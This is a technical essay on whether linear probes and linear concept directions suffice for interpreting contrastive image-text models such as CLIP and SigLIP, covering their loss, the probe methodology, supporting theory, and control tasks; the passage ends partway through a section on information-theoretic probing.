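# Do linear probes and linear features suffice for interpreting multimodal models?

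## Contrastive image–text models and the tools for reading them

A contrastive image–text model consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for text, which turn their inputs into vectors in a shared space. Training pulls each image's vector towards that of its caption and pushes it away from those of other images' captions. Closeness in this space then measures how well a text fits an image. People use these models to search photo collections, to sort images into categories named in plain words, and to supply the visual input of larger multimodal language models. The best known is CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), which OpenAI released in 2021.

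An embedding, the vector for a whole image or text, is a list of several hundred numbers, none of which has an obvious meaning by itself. To find out what information it contains, researchers mostly look for a weighted sum of the numbers that predicts some property of the image, or for a direction in the space that corresponds to a concept. These linear tools take little compute to fit and are easy to inspect. They particularly suit CLIP because the model itself compares images with texts by a linear operation.

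### Two encoders and one loss

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. The image encoder is either a ResNet, a type of convolutional network, or a Vision Transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and processes them as a sequence. The text encoder is a Transformer like those used in language models. Each encoder ends in a matrix that maps its output into the shared space, which has between 512 and 1,024 dimensions depending on the version. CLIP uses only a matrix for this step, whereas earlier contrastive systems for images used a small non-linear network. The model then divides each vector by its length, so every embedding lies on a sphere of radius one.

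The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. If both vectors have length one, it equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. This cosine similarity is the only quantity CLIP computes from an image and a text together.

Training proceeds in batches of $N$ pairs, with $N$ = 32,768 in CLIP's case. Write $x_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $y_i$ for the embedding of its caption. The model computes all $N^2$ cosines between the images and captions in the batch, of which $N$ belong to true pairs, and training minimises

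$$
L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{t\,x_j\cdot y_i}}\right].
$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right caption for image $i$, out of all the captions in the batch. The second is the probability that it assigns to the right image for caption $i$, out of all the images. Both depend only on relative scores, so a true pair can have a modest cosine as long as the mismatched pairs have lower ones.

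The factor $t$ is the inverse of the temperature. Cosines range from −1 to 1, so with $t=1$, a caption with a cosine of 1 against 32,767 others at −1 would still receive a probability of only about 0.02%. CLIP therefore learns $t$ along with its other parameters, starting from 1/0.07 (about 14.3), with a cap of 100 that Radford and colleagues needed to keep training stable. At the cap, a lead of 0.1 in cosine multiplies the odds of one caption over another by $e^{10}$, roughly 22,000, so a small difference in angle can produce a confident prediction.

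*Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced SigLIP, a widely used successor to CLIP. SigLIP replaces the choice among captions with a separate yes-or-no decision for every image–caption pair. The loss term for each pair is $-\log\sigma\big(z_{ij}(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)\big)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 otherwise, and $b$ is a learned offset.

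### Zero-shot classification as a linear readout

CLIP can sort images into categories for which nobody has given it labelled examples, a use that goes by the name of zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text for each category, such as "a photo of a cat", and the text encoder turns each one into a vector $w_k$. The model then assigns the image $x$ to the category with the largest $w_k\cdot x$, or, where the user wants probabilities, computes

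$$
p(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{t\,w_k\cdot x}}{\sum_{l}e^{t\,w_l\cdot x}}.
$$

Radford and colleagues point out that this is multinomial logistic regression, the standard linear classifier, with unit-length inputs, unit-length weights and no constant term. The weights of such a classifier are usually fitted to labelled images, but here the text encoder produces them from descriptions. Many users write several descriptions per category, and Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, average the resulting text embeddings and rescale the average to length one. There is still one weight vector per category, so the classifier stays linear. SigLIP's classifier is also linear. According to *BiCLIP* (2026), its users typically apply the formula above at test time. The offset $b$ cancels because it adds the same amount to every category's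 score.

A toy case in three dimensions makes the geometry visible. Suppose the text encoder gives

- "a photo of a cat": (0.8, 0.6, 0)
- "a photo of a dog": (0.6, 0.8, 0)

and the image encoder gives a certain picture the embedding (2/3, 1/3, 2/3). All three vectors have length one. The cat score is 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.733 and the dog score is 0.667. With $t=1$ the probability of "cat" would be 52%, close to a coin toss. At CLIP's starting value of 14.3 it is 72%, and at the cap of 100 it is 99.9%. The ranking is the same each time. What decides it is the sign of $(w_{cat}-w_{dog})\cdot x$, and since the difference of the two text vectors is (0.2, −0.2, 0), the border between cats and dogs is the plane on which the first two coordinates are equal. In 512 dimensions the border is a hyperplane, the flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it.

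Another picture has the embedding (2/3, 1/3, −2/3). Its cat and dog scores are the same as the first picture's, although the two embeddings are far apart, because both prompts have a zero in the third coordinate. Perhaps that coordinate separates photographs taken indoors from those taken outdoors. The cat and dog scores would not reflect this difference, but someone with labelled indoor and outdoor photographs could find it at once.

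### Probes

Finding such things is the job of a linear probe, a term that goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They take the vector $h$ that a trained network computes at some layer and fit

$$
\hat{p}=\operatorname{softmax}(Wh+b)
$$

to predict a label, adjusting only the matrix $W$ and the constants $b$. The network itself stays frozen: no training signal flows back from the probe into the encoder. Alain and Bengio compare the device to a thermometer, which should take a reading without changing the temperature. Fitting the probe is a convex problem, which means that it has no false optima in which the procedure could get stuck, so a poor score is hard to blame on bad luck in the fitting. For a property that comes in degrees, such as the number of objects or the distance to a car, a linear regression $\hat{y}=w\cdot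 h+b$ takes the place of the classifier.

The researcher runs every image through the encoder once, saves the vectors with their labels, fits $W$ on one part of the data, and scores the probe on a separate part. This separation is needed because a probe with enough coordinates can fit almost any labelling of its training data, even a random one. Radford and colleagues also penalise large weights, and they choose the strength of the penalty on a validation set before measuring accuracy on test images. A property is *linearly decodable* if a linear probe predicts it well under these conditions.

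For the Vision Transformer versions of CLIP, Radford and colleagues fit their linear probes to the encoder's output before the final matrix. In the smaller versions, this output has 768 coordinates, while the embedding that CLIP compares with text has 512. Leaving aside the rescaling to length one, any weighted sum of the 512 coordinates is also a weighted sum of the 768, but the reverse is not true, and the final matrix may discard information in the earlier output. A linear-probe score for CLIP therefore doesn't always describe the embedding that is compared with text.

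A non-linear probe follows the same protocol with a more flexible predictor. The most common is the MLP probe, after "multilayer perceptron", a small neural network with at least one hidden layer:

$$
\hat{p}=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_2\max(0,\,W_1h+b_1)+b_2\big).
$$

Kernel methods and polynomials in the coordinates serve the same purpose. Four points in a plane illustrate the gain over a linear probe. Suppose a property holds at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and fails at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear probe would need a score $w_1h_1+w_2h_2+b$ that is positive at the first pair of points and negative at the second. But the two scores in each pair add up to $2b$, which would have to be both positive and negative, so no linear probe works. An MLP probe with two hidden units can separate the pairs by computing $|h_1+h_2|$, which is 2 where the property holds and 0 where it fails.

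Radford and colleagues chose linear classifiers because they are inflexible. A method that can reshape the representation while it learns the task may hide the fact that the representation was poor to begin with. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) make a sharper version of this argument in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. If the encoder gives different inputs different vectors, a powerful enough predictor can memorise which vector goes with which answer, which makes nearly every encoder appear to represent everything. Restricting the probe makes its success informative, though how informative is disputed.

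### Concept directions

A linear probe for a yes-or-no property learns one vector of weights, which can naturally be thought of as the concept's direction. Another way to get a direction is to take pairs of inputs that differ in a single respect and average the differences between their embeddings. Word vectors are an early example, where adding a male-to-female vector to "king" gives a point near "queen". A direction can also come from subtracting CLIP's embedding of one caption from its embedding of another. Sparse autoencoders provide directions without any labels, by rewriting each vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

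These procedures need not agree, and the reason is more than noise. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two roles that a direction can play. Their setting is language models, but the algebra applies to any embedding. Suppose the vector for an input is a sum

$$
h=z_1a_1+z_2a_2+\dots+z_ma_m,
$$

where $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in that input. The *representation vector* $a_i$ tells how the embedding moves when the feature gets stronger. A *probe vector* $b_i$ is one for which $b_i\cdot h$ returns $z_i$. For this to work exactly, $b_i$ has to stand at right angles to the representation vectors of all the other features. It does not have to equal $a_i$.

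Garg and colleagues illustrate this with the features "cat" and "happy", and a numerical version needs only two dimensions. Suppose the representation vectors are (1, 0) for "cat" and (1, 1) for "happy", so a happy cat has the embedding (2, 1). The probe vector for "cat" is then (1, −1), which gives 1 for the happy cat, 1 for a gloomy cat at (1, 0), and 0 for a happy dog at (1, 1). The probe identifies cats perfectly, but it points 45 degrees away from the representation vector for "cat". Adding the probe vector to an embedding to make it more cat-like would also reduce its "happy" value by 1.

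### The linear representation hypothesis

Behind much of this work stands the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in the space of their activations. Elhage and colleagues popularised it in 2022 under the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new papers with the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They take over a distinction from Smith's 2024 essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*:

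- the weak form holds that *some* of the features a network uses are linear directions;
- the strong form holds that *all* of them are.

Smith's wording is slightly softer ("some or many", "all (or the vast majority of)"), and herates the weak form as well supported and the strong form as much more speculative. Lee and colleagues observe that the two also differ in how they could be refuted. A single feature with a different shape would refute the strong form, but no number of such features would refute the weak form, since its defender can always reply that they were not among the "some". Most papers still rely on the weak form, often as a general justification for using linear probes or sparse autoencoders in settings where nobody has tested it.

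Lee and colleagues propose replacing the general hypothesis with separate ones, each about a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. They also want researchers to specify whether each claim is about how a representation is formed or how it is used. For claims about formation, they call a feature "linearly represented" if some linear map predicts it with an average error below a stated tolerance. Linear probes measure this property, and "linearly decodable" is the safer name for it. The cat example shows why we also need a stronger term. In the stronger sense, a property is *linearly represented* if changing it moves the embedding along a fixed direction or within a fixed low-dimensional subspace.

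### Five questions in one

"Do linear methods suffice?" can therefore mean at least five things.

1. Is the information present? It is if any function at all, however contorted, recovers the property from the embedding.
2. Can a hyperplane separate it? This is linear decodability, and held-out probe accuracy is the evidence for it.
3. Does the property have a direction? That requires linear representation in the stronger sense.
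4. Do the directions combine by addition? If so, the embedding of a red cube is approximately one vector for "red" plus one for "cube", and the vector for "red" is the same one that appears in a red car.
5. Does the model use them? Then altering the embedding along the direction changes the model's output in the way that a change in the concept would.

The answers can differ, even in small examples. In the four-point example above, the information is present but no hyperplane separates the classes. Alain and Bengio give a more vivid example by printing the raw bytes of an image file beside the photograph of a lion that it encodes. Later processing can't add information about the lion to what the bytes already contain, but a person could recognize the lion quickly only from the photograph.

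A hyperplane can separate images with a concept from images without it even when adding the concept doesn't shift embeddings in a consistent direction. Suppose that adding a smile to three portraits shifts their embeddings by (1, 0), (1, 5) and (1, −5). If every unsmiling portrait has a first coordinate of 0, that coordinate detects the smile perfectly, but no single vector describes the shift. Even when the direction is consistent, embeddings may not be additive. If changing the color from blue to red moves a cube's embedding by one unit and a ball's by three units along the same line, the embeddings can't be sums of one fixed vector per color and one per shape.

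A yes to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a yes to the next, either. Garg and colleagues stress that linear probes can fail to recover features even when the features add up along fixed directions. For example, suppose three features lie in two dimensions, along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and only one is active at a time. A probe vector for the first feature must give zero on the other two. Those two span the whole plane, so the vector gives zero on everything. A nonlinear rule that checks which of the three lines the embedding lies on can still identify the active feature without error.

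A linear probe can detect information that the model doesn't use for a given task. In the toy version of CLIP, a probe could tell indoor from outdoor photographs perfectly by the third coordinate, but changing that coordinate alone would not alter the cat and dog scores. A multimodal language model that takes the image encoder's output as input may also use information that no linear probe on that output can detect, because the language model's later layers are non-linear.

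## Why contrastive training makes caption distinctions linear

The training loss explains much of why linear probes succeed on CLIP, even though an embedding can contain a property that no linear probe can detect. When that loss is as low as possible, a weighted sum of an image embedding's coordinates gives the relative odds of any two captions.

### The best possible scores

Training with the contrastive loss amounts to a guessing game: the model has to find the real caption of an image $I$ in a list of $N$, where the others come at random from the whole collection. Write $p(C\mid I)$ for the probability that image $I$ carries caption $C$, and $p(C)$ for how common the caption is overall. For a player who knew all these frequencies, Bayes' rule would give the probability that caption $C_j$ is the real one as

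$$
\frac{r(I,C_j)}{\sum_k r(I,C_k)},\qquad r(I,C)=\frac{p(C\mid I)}{p(C)}=\frac{p(I,C)}{p(I)\,p(C)}.
$$

The ratio $r$ is how often an image and a caption occur together divided by how often they would if captions were paired with images at random. It is 1 when the image and caption are unrelated.

CLIP's loss is lowest, on average, for a player who reports the true probabilities. The model's own probabilities have the same form as the expression above, with $e^{t\,x\cdot y}$ in place of $r$. At the optimum the two must therefore be proportional, which means that

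$$
t\,x\cdot y=\log r(I,C)+\text{const}.
$$

The logarithm of $r$ is called pointwise mutual information. If the loss only matched captions to images, the constant could differ from image to image. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026) prove in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* that the other half of the loss, which matches images to captions, makes the constant the same for all pairs. Their result also covers SigLIP's yes-or-no loss.

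Now take two captions, $A$ and $B$, and subtract their scores for the same image. The constant and $p(I)$ both cancel, and what remains is

$$
\log\frac{p(A\mid I)}{p(B\mid I)}=t\,(y_A-y_B)\cdot x+\log\frac{p(A)}{p(B)}.
$$

The left side is the log-odds between the captions. The right side has the form of a linear probe, with weights from the text encoder, as in zero-shot classification, and a constant term that is the same for every image. The image encoder can be non-linear, but the loss compares its output with captions through a dot product, so the encoder must complete any non-linear processing before that step.

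Suppose that "a photo of a cat" makes up 2% of the captions in a small collection and "a photo of a dog" 4%, and that given a particular picture their probabilities are 30% and 10%. Dividing each caption's probability given the picture by its overall frequency gives ratios of 15 and 2.5, so the cat score must exceed the dog score by log 6, or 1.79. This requires a lead of 0.018 in cosine similarity when $t$ is at its cap of 100, and 0.125 at CLIP's starting value of 14.3. Equal steps along $y_{cat}-y_{dog}$ multiply the odds by equal factors, so a picture whose cat ratio is 36 times its dog ratio needs exactly twice the lead.

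The true odds for the first picture are 3 to 1, because dog captions are twice as common. CLIP's zero-shot formula leaves out the term $\log p(A)/p(B)$, so it would give 6 to 1, as if both captions were equally frequent. A fitted probe can correct for this with its constant term.

### From single captions to classes

The labels in a probing dataset are seldom single captions. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, extend the argument to classes by assigning each class a group of captions. The weights for a class are the average text embedding of its group, multiplied by $t$, and the constant is the logarithm of the group's frequency. They then compare linear probes with the best classifier of any kind, linear or not, that has access to the image itself. Measured by cross-entropy (the average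 of minus the log probability given to the true label), the best linear probe falls short by at most

$$
\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2+2\Delta.
$$

- $\varepsilon_1$ measures how badly the caption groups track the labels. It is zero if, for every image, the probability of each group is proportional to the probability of its label.
- $\varepsilon_2$ measures how much the choice of caption within a group still depends on the image.
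- $\Delta$ is the largest gap between the model's scores and the optimal ones, over all images and captions.

The term $\varepsilon_2$ is needed because averaging text embeddings gives the average of the log ratios, while the evidence for the class is the log of the average ratio. Suppose the group for "dog" consists of two equally common captions, one about poodles and one about labradors, and a picture of a poodle has ratios of 100 and 1. The ratio for the whole group is 50.5, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 10, so the classifier understates the evidence for "dog" by a factor of five. With "a photo of a dog" and "an example of a dog", the two ratios would be nearly equal. Uesaka and colleagues expect $\varepsilon_2$ to be small for prompt templates like these.

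Contrastive training makes the log-odds between individual captions linear, but the distinction between two classes of captions need not be linear when a class contains very different captions. Suppose a model with only two dimensions has four equally common captions, "a red cube", "a red ball", "a blue cube" and "a blue ball". Their embeddings are at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), all divided by √2 to give them length one, and the picture of each object is at the same point as its caption. With $t=5$, the model gives each picture's own caption a probability of 98.7%. If people choose captions with these probabilities, this arrangement is an exact optimum of the contrastive loss. A line can separate any two of the captions, red from blue, and cubes from balls. But no linear probe can separate "red cube or blue ball" from "red ball or blue cube", which is the four-point problem again.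 Each class's average text embedding is (0, 0), so the weights are zero.

The bound is also very sensitive to $\Delta$. With two equally common classes, a classifier that always gives each class a probability of 50% has a cross-entropy of log 2, about 0.69, so the bound is uninformative if it permits a shortfall larger than that. A $\Delta$ of 0.35 is enough to make it uninformative. At $t=100$, this corresponds to a cosine error of 0.0035 for the worst pair of image and caption, and probably no trained model does better. The theorem gives a good reason to expect linear readability in general, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular probe will perform well.

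### Guarantees from graphs of images

A separate line of theory began with contrastive learning on images alone, where a matching pair is two random alterations of one photograph, such as crops or color changes. *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) describes the data with an "augmentation graph". Every altered picture is a node, and the weight $w(a,b)$ of the edge between two nodes is the probability that a randomly chosen photograph yields both. A crop of a cat and a crop of a dog almost never come from the same photograph, so the edge between them has almost no weight. Pictures of two very different French bulldogs may still be linked through a chain of pictures of intermediate bulldogs.

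Instead of CLIP's loss they analyse a relative that is easier to handle, the spectral contrastive loss:

$$
\mathcal{L}(f)=-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(a)\cdot f(a^+)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(f(a)\cdot f(a^-))^2\big].
$$

Here $a$ and $a^+$ are alterations of the same photograph, and $a^-$ is an alteration of another photograph drawn at random. Rearranging the terms shows that, up to a constant, this loss is the weighted squared error of $f(a)\cdot f(b)$ as an estimate of $w(a,b)/(w(a)\,w(b))$, where $w(a)$ is the total weight of the edges at $a$. The target is the earlier ratio $r$, without the logarithm. An embedding with $k$ dimensions usually can't match every ratio, and the best fit keeps the $k$ leading eigenvectors of the graph's normalised table of edge weights. Spectral clustering, a classical method for dividing a graph into groups, uses the same eigenvectors.

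These eigenvectors suit a linear probe because they reflect the graph's groups. If the graph splits into $k$ groups with no edges between them, all pictures in a group get the same embedding, and the embeddings of different groups are orthogonal. A linear probe can then assign any label to any group. With four dimensions for the four colored objects, even "red cube or blue ball" would be linearly decodable. It could not be decoded linearly above because there were only two dimensions for four groups.

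Real graphs don't fall apart so neatly, and HaoChen and colleagues need four assumptions:

1. Someone who sees only an altered picture can tell its label with an error rate of at most $\alpha$.
2. The graph has at most $m$ clusters. However one cuts it into $m+1$ parts, at least one part has a share of $\rho$ or more of its edge weight leading out.
3. The network is flexible enough to reach a minimum of the loss.
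4. The embedding has more than $2m$ dimensions, and at least twice as many as there are labels.

The error rate of the best linear probe is then at most of order $\alpha/\rho^2$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With $\alpha$ = 0.0001 and $\rho$ = 0.1, that would be about 1%. Earlier theories assumed that the two members of a pair are unrelated once the label is known, which is false for two crops of one photograph. This theorem does not require that assumption. Its fourth assumption is the hardest to accept for a model like CLIP, because an embedding of 512 dimensions allows for only 255 clusters, and the web surely has more kinds of picture than that. HaoChen and colleagues also give a version with a factor smaller than 2, but the number of dimensions must still exceed the number of clusters.

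HaoChen, Wei and colleagues tightened the result in *Beyond Separability* (2022). They assume that at most a share $\alpha$ of each picture's edge weight leads out of its cluster, whereas the earlier work limited only the average share. The probe's error is then of order $m\alpha^2/\lambda^2$, where $\lambda$ is large if the graph is hard to cut into more than $k$ pieces. For a handful of well-connected clusters and an $\alpha$ of 1%, the bound drops from the order of 1% to the order of 0.01%.

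The same work gives a condition under which a classifier trained to tell dogs from cats in photographs will also sort sketches, even though sketches and photographs may lie far apart in the embedding space and be only weakly connected. Roughly, it is enough that every sketched dog has several times more edge weight to photographed dogs than to photographed cats, provided this weight isn't vanishingly small. The guarantee is for a particular linear classifier, though, whose weights are the average embeddings of the classes multiplied by a power of the embeddings' covariance matrix, which emphasises the directions in which embeddings vary most.

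On Living-17, a benchmark in which training and test images show different subcategories of the same animals, an ordinary linear probe scored 54.7% on the new subcategories. Plain class averages scored 67.4%, and the version with the covariance matrix scored 72.0%. On the subcategories used for training, the ordinary probe was more accurate than the class averages. Many hyperplanes can separate the same training images, and the probe's low score on new subcategories came from fitting one that transferred badly, not from the embedding.

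*On Linear Separation Capacity of Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang, 2024) analyzes how altering pictures helps. It models each class as a curved surface of dimension $d$ in the space of images. Altering a picture moves it only along directions that don't matter, leaving $d_s$ directions that do. With $n$ unaltered pictures, a method can reliably learn a linearly separable representation only if the distance between the surfaces is at least on the order of $(\log n/n)^{1/d}$. With alterations, $d_s$ replaces $d$ in this bound. For a million pictures, going from 20 dimensions to 5 lowers the required distance from 0.57 to 0.11, ignoring constants.

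The theorems by HaoChen and colleagues and by Wang all concern a single modality. *On the Generalization of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2023) extends the spectral loss to image–text pairs. *Contrastive Learning Is Spectral Clustering On Similarity Graph* (2023) proves that CLIP's objective amounts to generalized spectral clustering on the graph that joins images to their captions, though the proof assumes a slightly different way of sampling pairs from the one CLIP uses. In such a graph, two photographs are close if the same captions suit them. Captions thus replace crops and color changes in determining which differences between pictures the model may ignore.

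### What different models have in common

If the loss fixes the scores, two models trained separately should end up with similar ones. Gupta and colleagues prove that the models' embeddings must then be similar too. Suppose two models with $d$ dimensions give the same cosines, and pick $d$ captions whose embeddings are linearly independent. An image's cosines with these captions give $d$ linear equations in $d$ unknowns, which determine the image's embedding. It follows that a single matrix converts every image embedding in one model into the corresponding embedding in the other, a property called linear identifiability. Because all embeddings have length one, this matrix must be a rotation, possibly with a reflection, and it also converts the text embeddings. This last step requires a sufficiently varied set of at least $d(d+1)/2$ images, or 131,328 for 512 dimensions.

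For models trained on different data, we must also assume that each dataset is a selection from the same underlying world, and that a caption's chance of being selected does not depend on its image. LAION-400M, the training set of one of the models that Gupta and colleagues examine, violates the second condition because its makers used CLIP to remove poorly matched image-caption pairs.

The prediction nevertheless held up well. Gupta and colleagues compared OpenAI's CLIP with three other image–text models: a CLIP trained on LAION-400M, SigLIP and FLAVA. They subtracted the mean from each set of embeddings, then used only images to fit a rotation from one model's embeddings to the other's. On photographs of pets, the rotation raised the cosine between the two models' embeddings of the same image from near zero to between 0.8 and 0.9. It also brought the two models' text embeddings much closer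 together. Unrestricted linear maps and small neural networks aligned the image embeddings even better but the text embeddings less well.

A linear probe that works on one model should therefore work on the other once the rotation is applied to its weights. Likewise, a property with a curved boundary in one model will have a curved boundary in the other. The theorem relates the two models' embeddings to each other, but doesn't explain why any concept would be linear in either.

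Latent-variable analyses try to supply such a reason. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond DAGs*, imagine that an image arises from a vector $z_x$ of factors it shares with its caption, such as the kind of object or scene, and from further factors of its own, such as background noise. The caption arises in the same way from its own version $z_t$ of the shared factors, plus matters of wording. They assume that

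- $z_x$ is spread evenly over a sphere,
- $z_t$ scatters around $z_x$ with a density proportional to $e^{\kappa\,z_t\cdot z_x}$, where $\kappa$ sets how tightly,
- the image determines its factors completely, and so does the caption.

At the optimum, the image embedding then equals $z_x$ up to a rotation or reflection and a constant shift. Every shared factor is therefore a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, and the embedding contains none of the factors specific to the image. Under these assumptions, the log ratio is $\kappa\,z_t\cdot z_x$ plus a constant, which has the same form as CLIP's score, so the model can reach the optimum by copying the shared factors into its embeddings. If the factors fill a box instead of a sphere, and the score uses distance instead of cosine similarity, Liu and colleagues recover each factor separately, up to their order and scale. CLIP doesn't meet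 the conditions for this stronger result because its embeddings lie on a sphere.

In simulations where the assumptions held, a linear regression between embeddings and true factors reached an $R^2$ of 99.5%. With other noise distributions and spaces, it stayed between 88.5% and 99.4%. The assumption that a caption determines all its factors is harder to accept than those about noise and space, because ten words can hardly specify several hundred continuous quantities.

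Nobody knows the true factors of real photographs, so the evidence for CLIP is indirect. Liu and colleagues passed CLIP's embeddings through FastICA, a method for finding statistically independent directions, and trained linear probes on two labelled images per ImageNet category. For two of CLIP's Vision Transformer versions, accuracy rose from 38.2% to 40.2% and from 45.0% to 45.5%. But FastICA is a linear map, so it can't make a non-linear property linear. It can only make a probe easier to fit from very few examples.

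### Where the argument gives out

The log-ratio argument covers only what captions distinguish. Suppose two photographs differ in, say, which way a car faces, and each caption is as probable for one as for the other. At the optimum, both have the same dot product with every caption embedding. If the caption embeddings span the whole space, the two photographs must have the same embedding, and no probe can tell them apart. If the caption embeddings leave some directions unused, the loss does not affect what the encoder puts there. A linear probe for such a property may perform near chance. If a non-linear probe succeeds on the same vectors, the information is present but not linearly encoded. If that probe also fails, the information has probably been lost.

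A property that captions never name can still be linearly decodable if captions name things that tend to occur with it. Few people write "indoors" under a photograph, but they do write "sofa" and "kitchen", and a probe can add up these clues. It will do well on ordinary photographs but will mistake a sofa on a beach for an indoor scene.

The number of dimensions is another limit. Uesaka and colleagues consider the table of scores for $N$ images and $N$ captions. When the scores are dot products in $d$ dimensions plus a constant, the table has rank at most $d+1$, so $d+1$ of its rows determine all the others. The table of true log ratios may have a far higher rank, in which case training cannot reach the optimum. Under the spectral loss, the embedding loses the weaker eigenvectors, which tend to carry the finer divisions. CLIP's loss probably has a similar effect. A probe would then separate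 dogs from cats easily but struggle with breeds, and a more flexible probe would do little to recover detail the embedding has lost.

An earlier layer may still hold detail that the final embedding loses. Uesaka and colleagues trained a CLIP model on about 12 million pairs and fitted linear probes for 13 image datasets. Average accuracy was 77.9% on the final embedding and 81.0% on the output just before the final matrix. The gap fits the idea that the last step removes useful detail, though it doesn't prove that rank is the cause. Their remedy represents each input as a weighted set of points and compares the sets with a partly non-linear similarity function. It raised the two averages to 79.1% and 82.5%. The comparison on the final embedding slightly favors their method because the probe gets extra coordinates, but the comparison before the final matrix doesn't have this advantage.

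Unit length causes other problems. It keeps CLIP's scores between $-t$ and $t$, whereas log ratios have no lower limit because some captions never go with some images. More important for anyone who wants to use a probe's direction, a property with three or more levels can't move an embedding along a straight line, because a straight line meets a sphere in at most two points. If the first coordinate goes from 0 to 0.5 to 1 as the number of objects grows, another coordinate has to fall from 1 to 0.87 to 0 to keep the length at one. A linear regression still recovers the count from the first coordinate without error, but adding a step in that direction to an embedding takes it off the sphere, and after rescaling it lands short of the intended value.

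Finally, the formula describes an optimum for the training data, but real models are trained on finite data with imperfect optimisation. As a result, the difference between two text embeddings, which should be the ideal set of weights, is likely to do worse than weights fitted to labelled images. A probe is also likely to fail on kinds of image that were rare in training, where the loss barely constrained the scores.

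## What a successful linear probe shows

Most claims that an encoder represents some property are based on a linear probe with a high score. Such a score can show that the property is linearly decodable, but not that it is linearly represented in the stronger sense or that the encoder's training contributed to the result.

### Labels from a coin

If $d+1$ points in $d$ dimensions are in general position, a hyperplane can separate them into two classes however they are labeled. General position means that no hyperplane passes through more than $d$ of the points. For example, the smaller CLIP embeddings have 512 dimensions, so a hyperplane can separate 513 such embeddings of photographs even if the labels were assigned by coin flips.

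Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 what happens with more points. Out of all $2^N$ ways to label $N$ points in general position, the share that a hyperplane can separate is

$$
\frac{1}{2^{N-1}}\sum_{k=0}^{d}\binom{N-1}{k}.
$$

With 512 dimensions, a linear probe can fit all but about one in 75,000 of the possible binary labelings of 900 photographs. It can fit exactly half of the labelings of 1,026 photographs, but only about one in four million of those of 1,200. A perfect fit to a few hundred training images is therefore no evidence that the model represents the labeled property. Only accuracy on held-out photographs can provide that evidence, because a probe trained on coin-flip labels would be right half the time on new photographs.

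### Control tasks

Holding out data helps only if the held-out examples are really new. In ordinary text, the same words appear in the training and test sentences, so a probe can do well by memorising each word's label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how far this can go. They trained probes on the word vectors of ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from a list of 45. They also trained probes on a *control task*, in which every distinct word is randomly assigned one of 45 labels and keeps it wherever it occurs. Grammar doesn't help predict these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. They defined a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

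A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real grammar task and 71.2% on the nonsense control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. An MLP probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer thus added 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task. Cutting that layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the MLP's selectivity to 16.6, with accuracy on the real task still at 97.2%. Dropout, a common remedy for overfitting, did not improve selectivity.

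Selectivity can also change the comparison between two layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second-layer probes were more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The first-layer probes may have been more accurate because word identity is easier to read there.

Image datasets have the same weakness when one object, person or scene appears in many pictures. The control must then assign random labels to whatever recurs, because no probe could predict labels drawn separately for each new picture. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the check on high probe accuracy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the control to its own data. Its probes predict which internal states from a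 language model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore gives all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position. The real probes beat the shuffled control by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in another. AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

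The control task relies on the questionable assumption that high control accuracy is due entirely to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which probes a language model with a prompt instead of a separate classifier, reports 74.48% accuracy on a control task for parts of speech. By selectivity, prompting would rank last among the probes compared, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. A representation that records word identity clearly makes random word labels easy to learn, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe.

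### Should the probe be simple?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes altogether. In their view the purpose of probing is to estimate the mutual information between a label $T$ and a representation $R$,

$$
I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R),
$$

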